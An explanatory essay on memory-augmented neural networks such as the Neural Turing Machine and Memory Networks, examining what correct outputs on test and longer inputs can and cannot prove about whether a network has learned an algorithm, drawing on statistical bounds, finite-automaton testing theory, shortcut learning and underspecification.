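# Judging generalisation claims for memory-augmented neural networks

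## The networks, their tasks and what is claimed for them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. A memory-augmented neural network also reads from, and usually writes to, a memory separate from its hidden state, which is the set of intermediate values it carries from one input to the next. The best-known designs appeared between 2014 and 2016: the Neural Turing Machine and the Differentiable Neural Computer from Google DeepMind, and Memory Networks and stack-augmented networks from Facebook AI Research.

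Researchers have claimed that memory-augmented neural networks learn an algorithm, such as copying or sorting, or a rule for reasoning about text. The usual evidence is that the network gives correct answers for inputs that were not in its training data. A network that had learned the algorithm would do this, but other procedures can also produce correct answers.

### Why add a memory

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and stores what it retains in its hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers that it recomputes at every step. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard recurrent network of the period, adds gates that protect some of those numbers from change. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) argues that this memory is typically too small and too compressed to hold facts accurately, and notes that recurrent networks have trouble even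 repeating a sequence they have just read.

Graves (2017), in *New Directions For Recurrent Neural Networks*, also objected that a larger hidden state needs more parameters, and so more computation. For the copying task described below, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, trained an LSTM with 1,352,969 parameters and a Neural Turing Machine with 17,162. The Neural Turing Machine had 128 memory slots, and adding more would not have increased its parameter count.

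The more important argument for claims about algorithms comes from Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016). In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, they argued that ordinary networks, which mix storage and computation in the same parameters and activity, cannot easily learn procedures that work regardless of the values involved. A computer program can apply one procedure to any data by changing the address it reads from. A separate memory makes such procedures easier for a network to express, but a given network may not have learned one, because training rewards correct answers however the network uses its memory slots.

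### Inside a Neural Turing Machine

A Neural Turing Machine has a memory and a controller. The memory has $N$ slots, each holding a vector (a list of numbers). The controller is the part of the network that takes the input and determines what to read from and write to the memory. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) compares the controller to a computer's processor.

An ordinary processor touches one address at a time. That is awkward for gradient descent, the usual training method, which nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error and so needs outputs that vary smoothly with the parameters. A Neural Turing Machine therefore reads from and writes to every slot at once, in different degrees. The degrees form a weighting $w_t$, a list of $N$ non-negative numbers that sum to 1 at each time step $t$. Reading returns the average of the slots under that weighting:

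$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\,M_t(i)$$

Writing takes two steps. An erase vector $e_t$, with entries between 0 and 1, fades the old contents, and an add vector $a_t$ supplies new ones:

$$\tilde{M}_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,[1 - w_t(i)\,e_t], \qquad M_t(i) = \tilde{M}_t(i) + w_t(i)\,a_t$$

The rest of the machinery produces the weighting. Lookup by content starts from a key $k_t$, which the controller emits and the network compares with every slot. The measure of likeness, $K$, is cosine similarity: 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles. A softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers summing to 1, converts the similarities into a weighting, and the key strength $\beta_t$ sets how far the best match dominates:

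$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta_t\,K[k_t, M_t(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_t\,K[k_t, M_t(j)])}$$

Content alone serves badly when the stored values are arbitrary. A routine that multiplies $x$ by $y$ has to find both numbers whatever they happen to be. So the network can also move by location. A gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1 first blends the content weighting with the weighting from the previous step. A shift weighting $s_t$ then rotates the result, for example one slot forward, and wraps round at the end of the memory:

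$$w^g_t = g_t\,w^c_t + (1 - g_t)\,w_{t-1}, \qquad \tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_j w^g_t(j)\,s_t(i-j)$$

With the gate at 0 the head, as the authors call each reading or writing unit, ignores content and steps on from where it last was. With the gate at 1 it jumps to a match and can then move to a neighbour. Unless the shift is perfectly crisp, each rotation smears the weighting over nearby slots, and a last operation sharpens it again with an exponent $\gamma_t \geq 1$:

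$$w_t(i) = \frac{\tilde{w}_t(i)^{\gamma_t}}{\sum_j \tilde{w}_t(j)^{\gamma_t}}$$

Consider one write and one read in a memory of three slots, each holding two numbers. The controller has to store (0, 1) in slot 2. Its write weighting is (0, 0.9, 0.1), which is slightly off target. The erase vector is (1, 1), the limit of the allowed range, and the add vector is (0, 1). To read the item back, the controller emits the key (1, 0), which matches slot 1, and shifts its focus to the next slot. The key strength is 5, the gate is 1, the shift weighting is 0.9 forward and 0.1 in place, and the sharpening exponent is 3.

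| Slot | Before the write | After erasing | After adding | Read weighting by content | After the shift | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.982 | 0.104 | 0.002 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1) | 0.011 | 0.885 | 0.998 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

The read returns about (0.10, 1.00). The 0.10 is left over from the old contents, because the write erased only nine tenths of slot 2. Without sharpening, the read would have returned (0.19, 0.89), with some of slot 1 mixed in. Rounding to the nearest binary vector gives (0, 1) in both cases, but such small errors can build up over a long sequence.

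### Memory Networks, stacks and the Differentiable Neural Computer

Memory Networks came out of work on question answering. In the version that Weston and colleagues built for text, the network stores each sentence of a story in its own slot. It then scores every stored sentence against the question $x$ and takes the best match, and searches again using the question and that first match together:

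$$o_1 = \arg\max_i\, s_O(x, m_i), \qquad o_2 = \arg\max_i\, s_O([x, m_{o_1}], m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the sentence in slot $i$ and $s_O$ is a learned scoring function. When asked where the milk is, the network should first retrieve the sentence in which Joe leaves the milk, then the one in which Joe travels to the office. A second scoring function ranks all known words as possible answers, and "office" should rank highest. Training required labels identifying the relevant sentences as well as the correct answers.

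Weston and colleagues split a Memory Network into four components: I converts the input, G updates the memory, O reads from it and R produces the response. G stands for "generalization", because a network might compress and generalise its memories at that stage. In the basic text model, G puts each new sentence in the next empty slot and leaves the others unchanged. Everywhere else in this literature, generalisation means giving correct answers on new inputs, and G has no special connection with that.

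Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed the need for sentence labels. They replaced the all-or-nothing choice of a sentence with attention weights, so that gradient descent could train the whole network from questions and answers alone. Each sentence gets two learned vectors, $m_i$ for matching and $c_i$ for output, and the question becomes a vector $u$. One read, which the authors call a hop, computes

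$$p_i = \text{Softmax}(u^\top m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i\,c_i$$

The next hop starts from $u + o$, so what the network has just read affects what it reads next. After the last hop, a learned matrix $W$ and a softmax turn $u + o$ into probabilities over answers. Most of the experiments used three hops. Slides for a talk on *End-to-End Memory Networks*, by Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, show the attention weights for a story in which John takes the milk and later moves to the hallway. When asked where the milk was, the network put 0.88 of its attention on the sentence about taking the milk in the first hop, and all of it there in the second. In the third hop, it put all its attention on the sentence about the move, and it answered "hallway". The controller can select what to read from this memory but cannot rewrite it.

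Stack-augmented networks restrict access instead. A stack is a pile that a program can reach only from the top, and several groups had attached one to a neural network in the early 1990s. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, had the network emit probabilities for pushing a new value, popping the top one or doing nothing. The new top of the stack is a blend of the three outcomes:

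$$s_t[0] = a_t[\text{PUSH}]\,\sigma(Dh_t) + a_t[\text{POP}]\,s_{t-1}[1] + a_t[\text{NO-OP}]\,s_{t-1}[0]$$

In this formula, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $\sigma(Dh_t)$, a number between 0 and 1, is the value that would be pushed. The elements below move up or down in the same proportions. Joulin and Mikolov wanted networks that could count and memorise, so they trained them on sequences generated by short programs, such as a run of *a*s followed by an equally long run of *b*s.

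Graves and colleagues designed the Differentiable Neural Computer to fix faults in its predecessor, the Neural Turing Machine. The older model could not prevent one block of data from overwriting another or free a slot for reuse, and it lost the order of its writes whenever the write head jumped. The newer network keeps a usage score for each slot and makes little-used slots available for writing. It also maintains a link matrix $L$, in which $L[i,j]$ is near 1 if the network wrote to slot $i$ directly after slot $j$. Multiplying a weighting over slots by $L$ shifts it to the slots written next, wherever they are in memory. Because the allocation scheme does not depend on the number of slots, a user can train the network with a small memory and enlarge that memory later without retraining.

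### Copying a sequence, answering a question

Researchers have tested these networks mostly on artificial tasks of two kinds. In the first kind, a short algorithm determines the correct output. The simplest of these tasks is copying. The network receives a series of random binary vectors, followed by a delimiter that marks the end of the input. It must then output the same vectors in the same order, with no further input. With three-bit vectors, if the input is 101, 001, 110 and a delimiter, the correct output is 101, 001, 110.

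Graves and colleagues trained networks to copy sequences of 1 to 20 eight-bit vectors. There are $2^{160}$ different sequences of length 20, so a network that copies new ones correctly cannot be looking them up among its training examples. The harder test is length generalisation, meaning correct answers on inputs longer than any in training.

The second kind of task uses language. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) published 20 question-answering tasks known as bAbI. A program simulates a small world in which characters move around and handle objects, describes the events in simple English and computes the correct answer to each question. A story in the form of the second task might read: "Mary is in the garden. Mary picked up the lamp. John went to the kitchen. Where is the lamp?" The answer, "garden", depends on the first two sentences, and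 the third is a distraction.

The language has about 150 words, and a task typically involves four characters, six places and three objects. Each task came with 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions from the same simulation. Weston and colleagues counted 95% correct as a pass, a threshold they called arbitrary.

"Towards AI-Complete Question Answering" introduced the 20 bAbI tasks, each meant to show clearly, by a pass or a failure, what a system can do. The paper's discussion is more cautious about passes. It says that a system that fails a task will probably fail on real problems that need the same kind of reasoning, but that a system that solves all 20 is not necessarily close to full reasoning.

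### The inference from answers to algorithms

In 2014, Graves and colleagues set out to show that the Neural Turing Machine solves its tasks "by learning compact internal programs", and they called generalisation well beyond the training range the hallmark of such solutions. That inference is reasonable. A program for copying might write each vector to the next free slot, return to the start and read the slots back in order. These steps don't depend on the length of the sequence, so a network that ran the program should copy 100 vectors as readily as 20, provided the memory has enough slots.

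The inference examined here is that a network has learned the copying program because it copies sequences much longer than those it trained on. Graves and colleagues found that their network kept copying past length 20 while the LSTM did not. They took this to suggest that their network had learned some form of copy algorithm, and only then inspected its memory to find out which. Success on longer sequences supports that conclusion only if few other procedures would also succeed, because passing the test does not show which of them the network learned.

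*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to distinguish images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, since the moons were smaller. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that succeed on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it.

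Tests of memory-augmented networks often use inputs outside the training distribution, such as longer ones, but a network can pass these tests using the wrong procedure. For these networks, a shortcut is therefore any procedure that gives the right answers on the tested inputs, inside or outside the training distribution, without being the intended algorithm or rule. In the story about the lamp, one shortcut is to answer with the place named in the sentence before the lamp first appears. This gives "garden" without keeping track of anybody, but it gives the wrong answer if Mary then walks to the hall with the lamp.

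### Three claims about a network that copies

"The network has learned to copy" can mean at least three things. The weakest, a distributional claim, is that the network is usually right on inputs drawn the way the test inputs were drawn. A functional claim is that it is right on every input of the task, up to a stated limit such as the size of the memory. For the 128-slot Neural Turing Machine, the limit is 128 vectors, after which the shifts wrap round and new writes destroy old ones. A mechanistic claim is that the network reaches its answer by a particular named procedure.

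The distributional claim can be true even when the functional claim is false. For example, a network might copy perfectly unless the same vector occurs three times in a row. Among random sequences of 20 eight-bit vectors, about one in 3,600 contains such a run. A test of 1,000 sequences would miss the fault about three times in four, and if the test included one such sequence, the network would still score 99.9%. That may be good enough for someone who only ever needs to copy random vectors, but not for someone whose data contain long runs of zeros.

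The functional claim can be true even if the mechanistic claim is false. Suppose one network writes the vectors to consecutive slots, then returns to the first slot and reads them in order. Another puts each vector in any free slot with a tag for its position, then finds the vectors by looking up the tags in order. Each slot in the copy experiments had room for such a tag, because it held 20 numbers and a vector took up only eight. Both networks could copy every sequence up to the limit correctly. The claim that the network steps through consecutive slots would be true only of the first, and comparing their answers could not reveal which network was which.

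A true mechanistic claim also does not guarantee the functional one, because a network may follow the named procedure imprecisely. Without sharpening, the shift from the worked example (0.9 forward, 0.1 in place) leaves 73% of the weighting on the correct slot after three steps and only 12% after 20. Such a network steps through consecutive slots, but it would copy short sequences and garble long ones.

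## What a finite set of correct outputs can prove

Suppose a network has answered every test input correctly and the tester knows nothing else about it. The tester then has output-only evidence, which is a record of inputs and answers without access to the memory or parameters. How much this evidence can prove is partly a mathematical question, and statisticians and automata theorists had answered much of it long before anyone trained a Neural Turing Machine.

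### Random tests and the error rate

The distributional claim is the easiest to support. Let $p$ be the network's error rate, the probability that it gives a wrong answer to an input from the same source as the tests. If the tester draws $n$ inputs independently, the network passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% bound is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

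$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, this gives 0.3%. A network with a higher error rate would pass all 1,000 tests less than one time in 20.

The copying network that fails only when three identical vectors occur in a row has a failure rate of about 0.03%, well below this bound. A tester would need about 11,000 random sequences for a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

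The bound also assumes that the tests played no part in choosing the network. Suppose a researcher trains 20 networks, each with a true error rate of 0.3%, gives each its own 1,000 tests and reports the best. The chance that at least one network passes all its tests is 64%. Correcting for choosing among 20 networks roughly doubles the bound, to $6/n$.

Inputs from another source are a different matter. Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the tester draws input $x$, and $Q(x)$ for the probability that a later user supplies it. If no input is more than $k$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then

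$$p_Q = \sum_{x\ \text{wrong}} Q(x) \;\le\; k \sum_{x\ \text{wrong}} P(x) = k\,p_P$$

Suppose the tester draws lengths from 1 to 20 equally often, and the user copies only sequences of length 20. Then $k$ is 20, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 6%. That is about right, since about 50 of the 1,000 tests had length 20, and 3/50 is 6%. If the user copies sequences of length 21, there is no finite $k$, because the tester never draws that length. The network could fail on all of them, and more tests at lengths 1 to 20 would not rule that out.

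### Every finite test leaves rivals

The functional claim covers every input, so it needs more than a low error rate. In the parity task, which is smaller than copying, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is even or odd. There are 2,046 strings of one to ten symbols. After a tester has checked 1,000 of them, either answer is still possible for each of the other 1,046. So $2^{1046}$ functions on these strings agree with every test, and only one of them is parity.

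Checking all 2,046 strings would settle the question for lengths up to ten. Exhaustive testing is possible in principle for any task with a limit on its inputs, including copying with a 128-slot memory, but the $2^{1024}$ sequences of 128 eight-bit vectors are too many to test in practice. With no limit on length, exhaustive testing is impossible even in principle. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has $N$ inputs, a machine may behave correctly for the first $N$ and differently from then on.

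### Machines with a known number of states

However, a finite set of tests can establish how a machine behaves on every input of every length if the machine is a finite automaton known in advance to have at most $m$ states. A finite automaton has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input symbol. In 1956 Edward Moore, in "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines", studied what an experimenter can learn about such a machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, independently showed how to build the finite set of tests.

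Chow's theorem concerns a known machine of $n$ states and an unknown one of at most $m$. Each test string has three parts. The first takes the known machine to some state and then through one transition, and the test set covers every transition this way. The second part can be any string of up to $m-n$ symbols, and the tester includes all of them in case the unknown machine has extra states. The third part identifies the state reached, using a set of strings that includes, for any two states of the known machine, one that produces different outputs. Chow proved that these tests are enough to show whether the two machines are equivalent, because each extra symbol allowed in the second part distinguishes at least one more state of the unknown machine until all are distinguished.

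The parity machine has two states, even and odd, and outputs the parity after each symbol. An input of 0 distinguishes the states, because the machine outputs the parity without changing it. If the unknown machine also has at most two states and is reset before each test, Chow's method needs only the test strings 00, 100 and 110.

For the proof, call the starting state $s$. From $s$, the machine outputs "even" on a 0. After a 1, it outputs "odd" on a 0, so the 1 must have moved it to the other state, $t$. In 00, the second 0 yields "even", so a 0 leaves the machine in $s$. In 100, the last 0 yields "odd", so a 0 leaves it in $t$. In 110, the last 0 yields "even", so a 1 takes it from $t$ back to $s$. That fixes all four transitions and their outputs, which are those of the parity machine.

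A different machine with three states can pass the same tests. Its states record whether the input so far contains no 1s, exactly one, or at least two, and it outputs "odd" only for exactly one.

| Input | Parity machine | Three-state rival |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | even, even | even, even |
| 100 | odd, odd, odd | odd, odd, odd |
| 110 | odd, even, even | odd, even, even |
| 1110 | odd, even, odd, odd | odd, even, even, even |

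For a tester who allows three states, the recipe produces six strings: 000, 010, 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. The last of these exposes the rival. For parity the number of strings doubles with every extra state that the tester allows:

| Most states the unknown machine may have | Test strings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 3,072 |
| 22 | 3,145,728 |
| 102 | about $4 \times 10^{30}$ |

Catching some rivals does take this many tests. Moore described machines that work like combination locks, and it is easy to build a parity machine this way. It answers correctly unless the string begins with a particular code of 20 symbols, after which it gives the opposite parity. It needs only 22 states, with one for each stage of the code and the usual two for everything else. It passes every test of 20 symbols or fewer. A random longer string has about a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it, so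 three million random strings would give a 95% chance of catching this one rival. Chow's suite, which is about the same size, is certain to catch every faulty machine with up to 22 states.

The method works well when the number of states is small and an engineer has reason to trust the limit. Chow applied it by hand to software designs. One design, for a process control system, had five states and four input signals, and 48 test sequences revealed a subtle error that less thorough methods could have missed. But Chow left the value of $m$ to "human judgment", and in each trial assumed that the correct design had as many states as the one under test.

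### Why the exception does not reach a network's memory

For a network with real-valued memory, nobody has a useful value of $m$. Suppose, for example, that a network stores the parity as +1 or −1 but loses 1% of the value at each step, and misreads the value once its magnitude falls below 0.01. It is right on every string of up to 458 symbols and unreliable after that. An automaton with the same behaviour would need about 900 states, although the network appears to store a single bit.

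Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of states is, strictly speaking, finite. At 32 bits per number, the 128 slots of 20 numbers in the copying experiments have $2^{81{,}920}$ possible contents. Chow's test suite grows exponentially with the number of states, so a suite based on this bound would be far too large to run.

Vaandrager and Melse think a small bound on the number of states is unrealistic even for ordinary software, because each additional true-or-false variable can double it. They instead assume that a fault may add many states, but that the tester can reach each of them within $k$ inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. They proved that two standard ways of generating tests catch every fault of this kind. This result helps when the correct machine is small. A machine that copies 20 eight-bit vectors needs a different state for each of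 $2^{160}$ sequences, so a tester could not visit even the correct machine's states.

A tester might limit the size of the program that the network computes, instead of the number of its states. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, studied a learner that sees the correct answer for every string up to some length and returns the simplest hypothesis that fits. If the truth is a finite automaton with at most $c$ states, strings of length up to $2c-2$ are enough to identify it. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no computable bound on the length exists. With such a bound, an algorithm could decide whether two grammars describe the same language by comparing them on every string up to that length, and logicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this.

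Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, extended this negative result to transformers, the networks behind current language models, with as few as two layers. They worked with C-RASP, a small programming language that matches what an idealised transformer can compute. With fixed precision, as on a real computer, a length bound does exist, but it is exponential in the size of the program, and they proved that some programs require strings that long. Later in 2026, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* gave a tight bound, also exponential, on the number of training examples. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that C-RASP has nevertheless predicted well which tasks real transformers extend to longer inputs. A theory can therefore predict well what usually happens without giving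 a tester a practical length at which to stop.

### Two procedures with the same answers

Even a complete test would not establish a mechanistic claim. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and puts it in its place among those already sorted. Given 3, 1, 2, it builds 3, then 1 3, then 1 2 3. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest number left and moves it to the output, so it outputs 1, then 2, then 3. Both return the same list for every input. On an ordinary computer, the running time might reveal the method, because insertion sort finishes quickly on a list that is already in order. A Neural Turing Machine takes one step per input or output item whatever the list contains, so its timing does not reveal the method.

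Chow's theorem recovers some structure, since any two automata with the same behaviour reduce to the same minimal state diagram. But the diagram shows only which input histories the machine must distinguish, not how it stores them. The parity machine's two states could be stored as two values of one number, as the top of a stack, or as a tally of 1s spread over a hundred slots.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) gives the best-known argument that behaviour does not show what process produced it. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers recording every one in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine picks at random a recorded conversation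 that begins with it and prints the second sentence. For each later reply, it picks from the conversations that match the whole exchange so far, until the hour ends. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand.

Philosophers still dispute what this implies about intelligence. One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Whichever view is right, a finite set of correct outputs cannot prove a claim about process, such as that a network sorts by insertion, because a table of lists with their sorted versions would give the same answers without sorting anything.

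Block considered the objection that such a machine is too big to exist. If there are roughly $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour-long conversation contains 100 of them, the machine would need $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. That is a fair reply when the argument is about a definition of intelligence, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt a claim about a particular trained network, which has a known and modest size.

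### What a parameter count rules out

One objection to the lookup-table explanation is that a small network has no room for a table. On this argument, the network must have learned something more compact, and the copying algorithm is the most compact way to copy.

The first half of this reply is sound. The parameters of the Neural Turing Machine that learned to copy hold about 549,000 bits, at 32 bits each. A table of all sequences of two eight-bit vectors has 65,536 entries of 16 bits, which is over a million bits. The network could not have stored even that table entry by entry, let alone one for 20 vectors.

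Showing that a network has no lookup table does not prove that it learned the copying algorithm. The LSTM from the same experiments is a counterexample. Its parameters hold about 43 million bits, and a table for three-vector sequences would take about 400 million, so it could not have stored a table for long sequences. Yet it stopped copying correctly soon after length 20, so whatever it had learned was more compact than a table but less general than the algorithm.

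The faulty parity machine with the 20-symbol lock shows how much room a network has for exceptions. Its full transition table, with 22 states and two input symbols, fits in 264 bits, while the table for true parity takes 8 bits. A network with 549,000 bits of parameters has room for either. Only a preference for short programs favours true parity, and how strongly training has that preference, if at all, is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues assume a learner that always returns the simplest hypothesis, but nobody has shown that gradient descent does this.

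Where a preference for simplicity exists, it can also favour the shortcut. In the story about Mary and the lamp, the shortcut is simpler than tracking who carries what. An addition procedure that passes a carry along only a few digits may be easier to learn than the full rule, and some trained networks fail on long carries. Simplicity supports the intended rule only when the tests have ruled out every simpler procedure.

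Limits on memory also rule out some procedures but not others. A network with 128 slots cannot use a procedure that needs 1,000, but it has enough for either stepping through the slots or looking up position tags. Citing the number of slots or parameters also goes beyond output-only evidence, because it relies on a fact about the inside of the network. Block likewise observed that people who would define intelligence as sensible conversation without an exponentially growing search had already accepted that internal processing matters.

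### Equal scores from different networks

In practice, training does not reliably settle on one solution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score about the same on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one.

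D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from a more familiar problem. Doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and one image classifier came to rely on the ink. The ink helps to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any model that scores as well as possible will use it, and retraining will reproduce the defect. In an underspecified problem, a model with the right structure could score just as well as the others, but training may not produce it.

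To detect this, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, which sets the random starting point of a training run. After checking that the models had nearly equal held-out scores, they compared them on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. The models' stress-test results differed in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A uniform drop in performance would instead have pointed to a mismatch between the training data and the new inputs.

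Researchers have since tried to measure the problem and allow for it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures how far a task is from having a unique solution by counting the distinct models that fit equally well. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes variation between seeds in the statistics used to compare medical imaging models, so stronger evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

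The effect persists in newer models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on a speech recognition model adapted with six different seeds. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, the word error rates of the six versions differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. With three seeds and a decoder four times as large, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

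These numbers do not show whether the six versions used different procedures or carried out the same procedure with different accuracy. They do show that a held-out score cannot determine how a network will behave on other inputs, and that a result from one Neural Turing Machine describes only one training run. Researchers have since found networks that solve the same task by different procedures. Repeating the training with several seeds is therefore a useful check, but agreement between the runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run may learn the same shortcut if it is easy to learn and the tests never penalise it.

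## Evidence from longer inputs

A network that makes no errors on sequences of 1 to 20 vectors could still have any error rate at length 21. Researchers who wanted to claim that a network had learned an algorithm have therefore usually tested it on inputs longer than any in training. Such tests are good at distinguishing a loop that handles one item at a time from a procedure tied to the training lengths, such as compressing the whole sequence into a fixed-size hidden state, but they don't reveal a shortcut that works at every length.

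### Copying, repeating and recalling

After training their Neural Turing Machine to copy sequences of up to 20 vectors, Graves and colleagues tested it on longer ones. They published plots of the network's output beside the correct copy for one sequence each of length 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120. Up to length 50, the network made very few mistakes. At length 120 it made a few more, including a serious one in which it output a single vector twice, so every later vector came out one place late. The LSTM got a shorter opening stretch right as the sequences grew longer.

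With 128 memory slots, any program that stores one vector per slot fails beyond 128 vectors, so a failure at length 130 would not count against the claim that the network had learned such a program. But 120 vectors fit in the memory, so the error at that length shows that the functional claim is false of this network. The mechanistic claim could still be true, because a read head that failed to advance for one step would produce exactly this error. A network that looked up position tags and lost a step in its count would also produce it.

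The score for the same slip also depends heavily on how the tester marks the copy. If the slip had come halfway through the 120 vectors, the second half would have matched the target only by chance, on about half of its bits. The network would then have scored about 75% if the tester counted correct bits, about 50% if the tester counted correct vectors, and zero if the tester accepted only a perfect copy.

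In the repeat-copy task, the network reads a sequence and a number, outputs the sequence that many times and then emits an end marker. Graves and colleagues trained an LSTM and a Neural Turing Machine on sequences of up to ten vectors and up to ten repeats, and both solved the task perfectly within that range. They then doubled each limit in turn. With longer sequences, the Neural Turing Machine remained almost perfect. With more repeats, it still copied the sequence fairly accurately but did not keep track of how many repeats it had completed, and it emitted the end marker after every repeat from the twelfth onwards. It had learned a copying routine that it could run more often than in training, but no general way to stop. Graves and colleagues thought this was probably because the network received the number of repeats as a single scaled value, which does not extend easily beyond the training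 range.

In the associative recall task, the network reads a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then is shown one item again and must return the one that followed it. Training lists had two to six items. With a feedforward controller, which has no hidden state of its own, the Neural Turing Machine was nearly perfect on lists of up to 12 items, and its average cost at 15 items was still below 1 bit per sequence. The cost depends on the probability the network gave to the correct answer. It is 18 bits if the network guesses all 18 bits, and 1 bit if it gives the correct answer a probability of one half. An average below 1 bit could therefore come from slightly uncertain answers on every list, or from confident, correct answers on most lists and bad errors on a few.

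Graves and colleagues also listed sorting among the algorithms that a Neural Turing Machine can infer. However, they reported sorting results for only one size, in which the network received 20 vectors and had to output the 16 with the highest priority, so they had no evidence from longer inputs for this task.

### Counting and matching brackets

Some tasks have so few inputs that a length test is nearly exhaustive. When the task is to continue a run of *n* *a*s with an equally long run of *b*s, there is only one sequence for each *n*. Joulin and Mikolov trained stack-augmented networks with *n* below 20, tested them up to 60, and reported the percentage of values of *n* that each network handled correctly. A network that succeeds only on the training range scores about a third. The plain recurrent network scored 25% and the stack network 100%. This result supports a functional claim for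 *n* up to 60, but the sequences formed a continuous stream, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of the preceding sequence.

The result does not show that the stack was necessary. An LSTM, which has no separate memory, scored 100% on three of the five counting tasks, and Joulin and Mikolov expected that a finer search over its settings would raise its score to 100% on the other two.

On one of the five tasks, in which a run of *a*s and a run of *b*s are followed by as many *c*s as both runs combined, the stack network scored 43.3%. It scored 100% when Joulin and Mikolov rounded its stack operations at test time, making each step entirely a push or entirely a pop. The improvement suggests that the network had learned a correct series of operations but was carrying them out imprecisely. However, the 100% score is for the rounded network, which differs from the one that training produced.

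A network can't match several kinds of bracket by counting alone. To close the brackets in "([" correctly, it has to remember which one it opened last, which a stack lets it do. In *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained several small networks on 5,000 correctly nested strings of 2 to 50 symbols and tested them on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. After each symbol, the network had to predict every symbol that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if all these predictions were right. With two kinds of bracket, their simplest stack network scored between 99.96% and 100% in ten runs, while no LSTM run scored above 4.1%.

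Earlier researchers had used an easier test, in which an LSTM predicted the last closing bracket of a string almost perfectly. Suzgun and colleagues pointed out that a network could pass by keeping a separate count for each kind of bracket and closing the kind whose count is above zero. In "([]" the round count is 1 and the square count is 0, so the missing symbol is ")". This shortcut works on strings of any length, so testing on longer strings would never expose it. Requiring a prediction after every symbol would expose it, because after "([" both counts are 1, but the only valid closing bracket is "]".

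### How much success counts as success

Researchers have meant different things by generalising to longer inputs. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) built a network that reads only a few memory slots at a time and can therefore use millions. They trained it on associative recall with sequences of up to 10,000 and wrote that it generalised to 200,000. In the caption to the supporting graph, however, they claimed only that the network did "much better than chance", where chance is a loss of 48 bits.

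Rae and colleagues used the same standard in a task with handwritten characters, where the network must learn the label of each new character from a few examples. They trained several memory-augmented networks on sequences of at most about 130 steps and tested them on about 5,000 steps with 500 characters. All did much better than chance, which they took as a sign that the networks were learning generalisable solutions. But chance was 0.2%, so even a network with only 10% accuracy would do fifty times better than chance.

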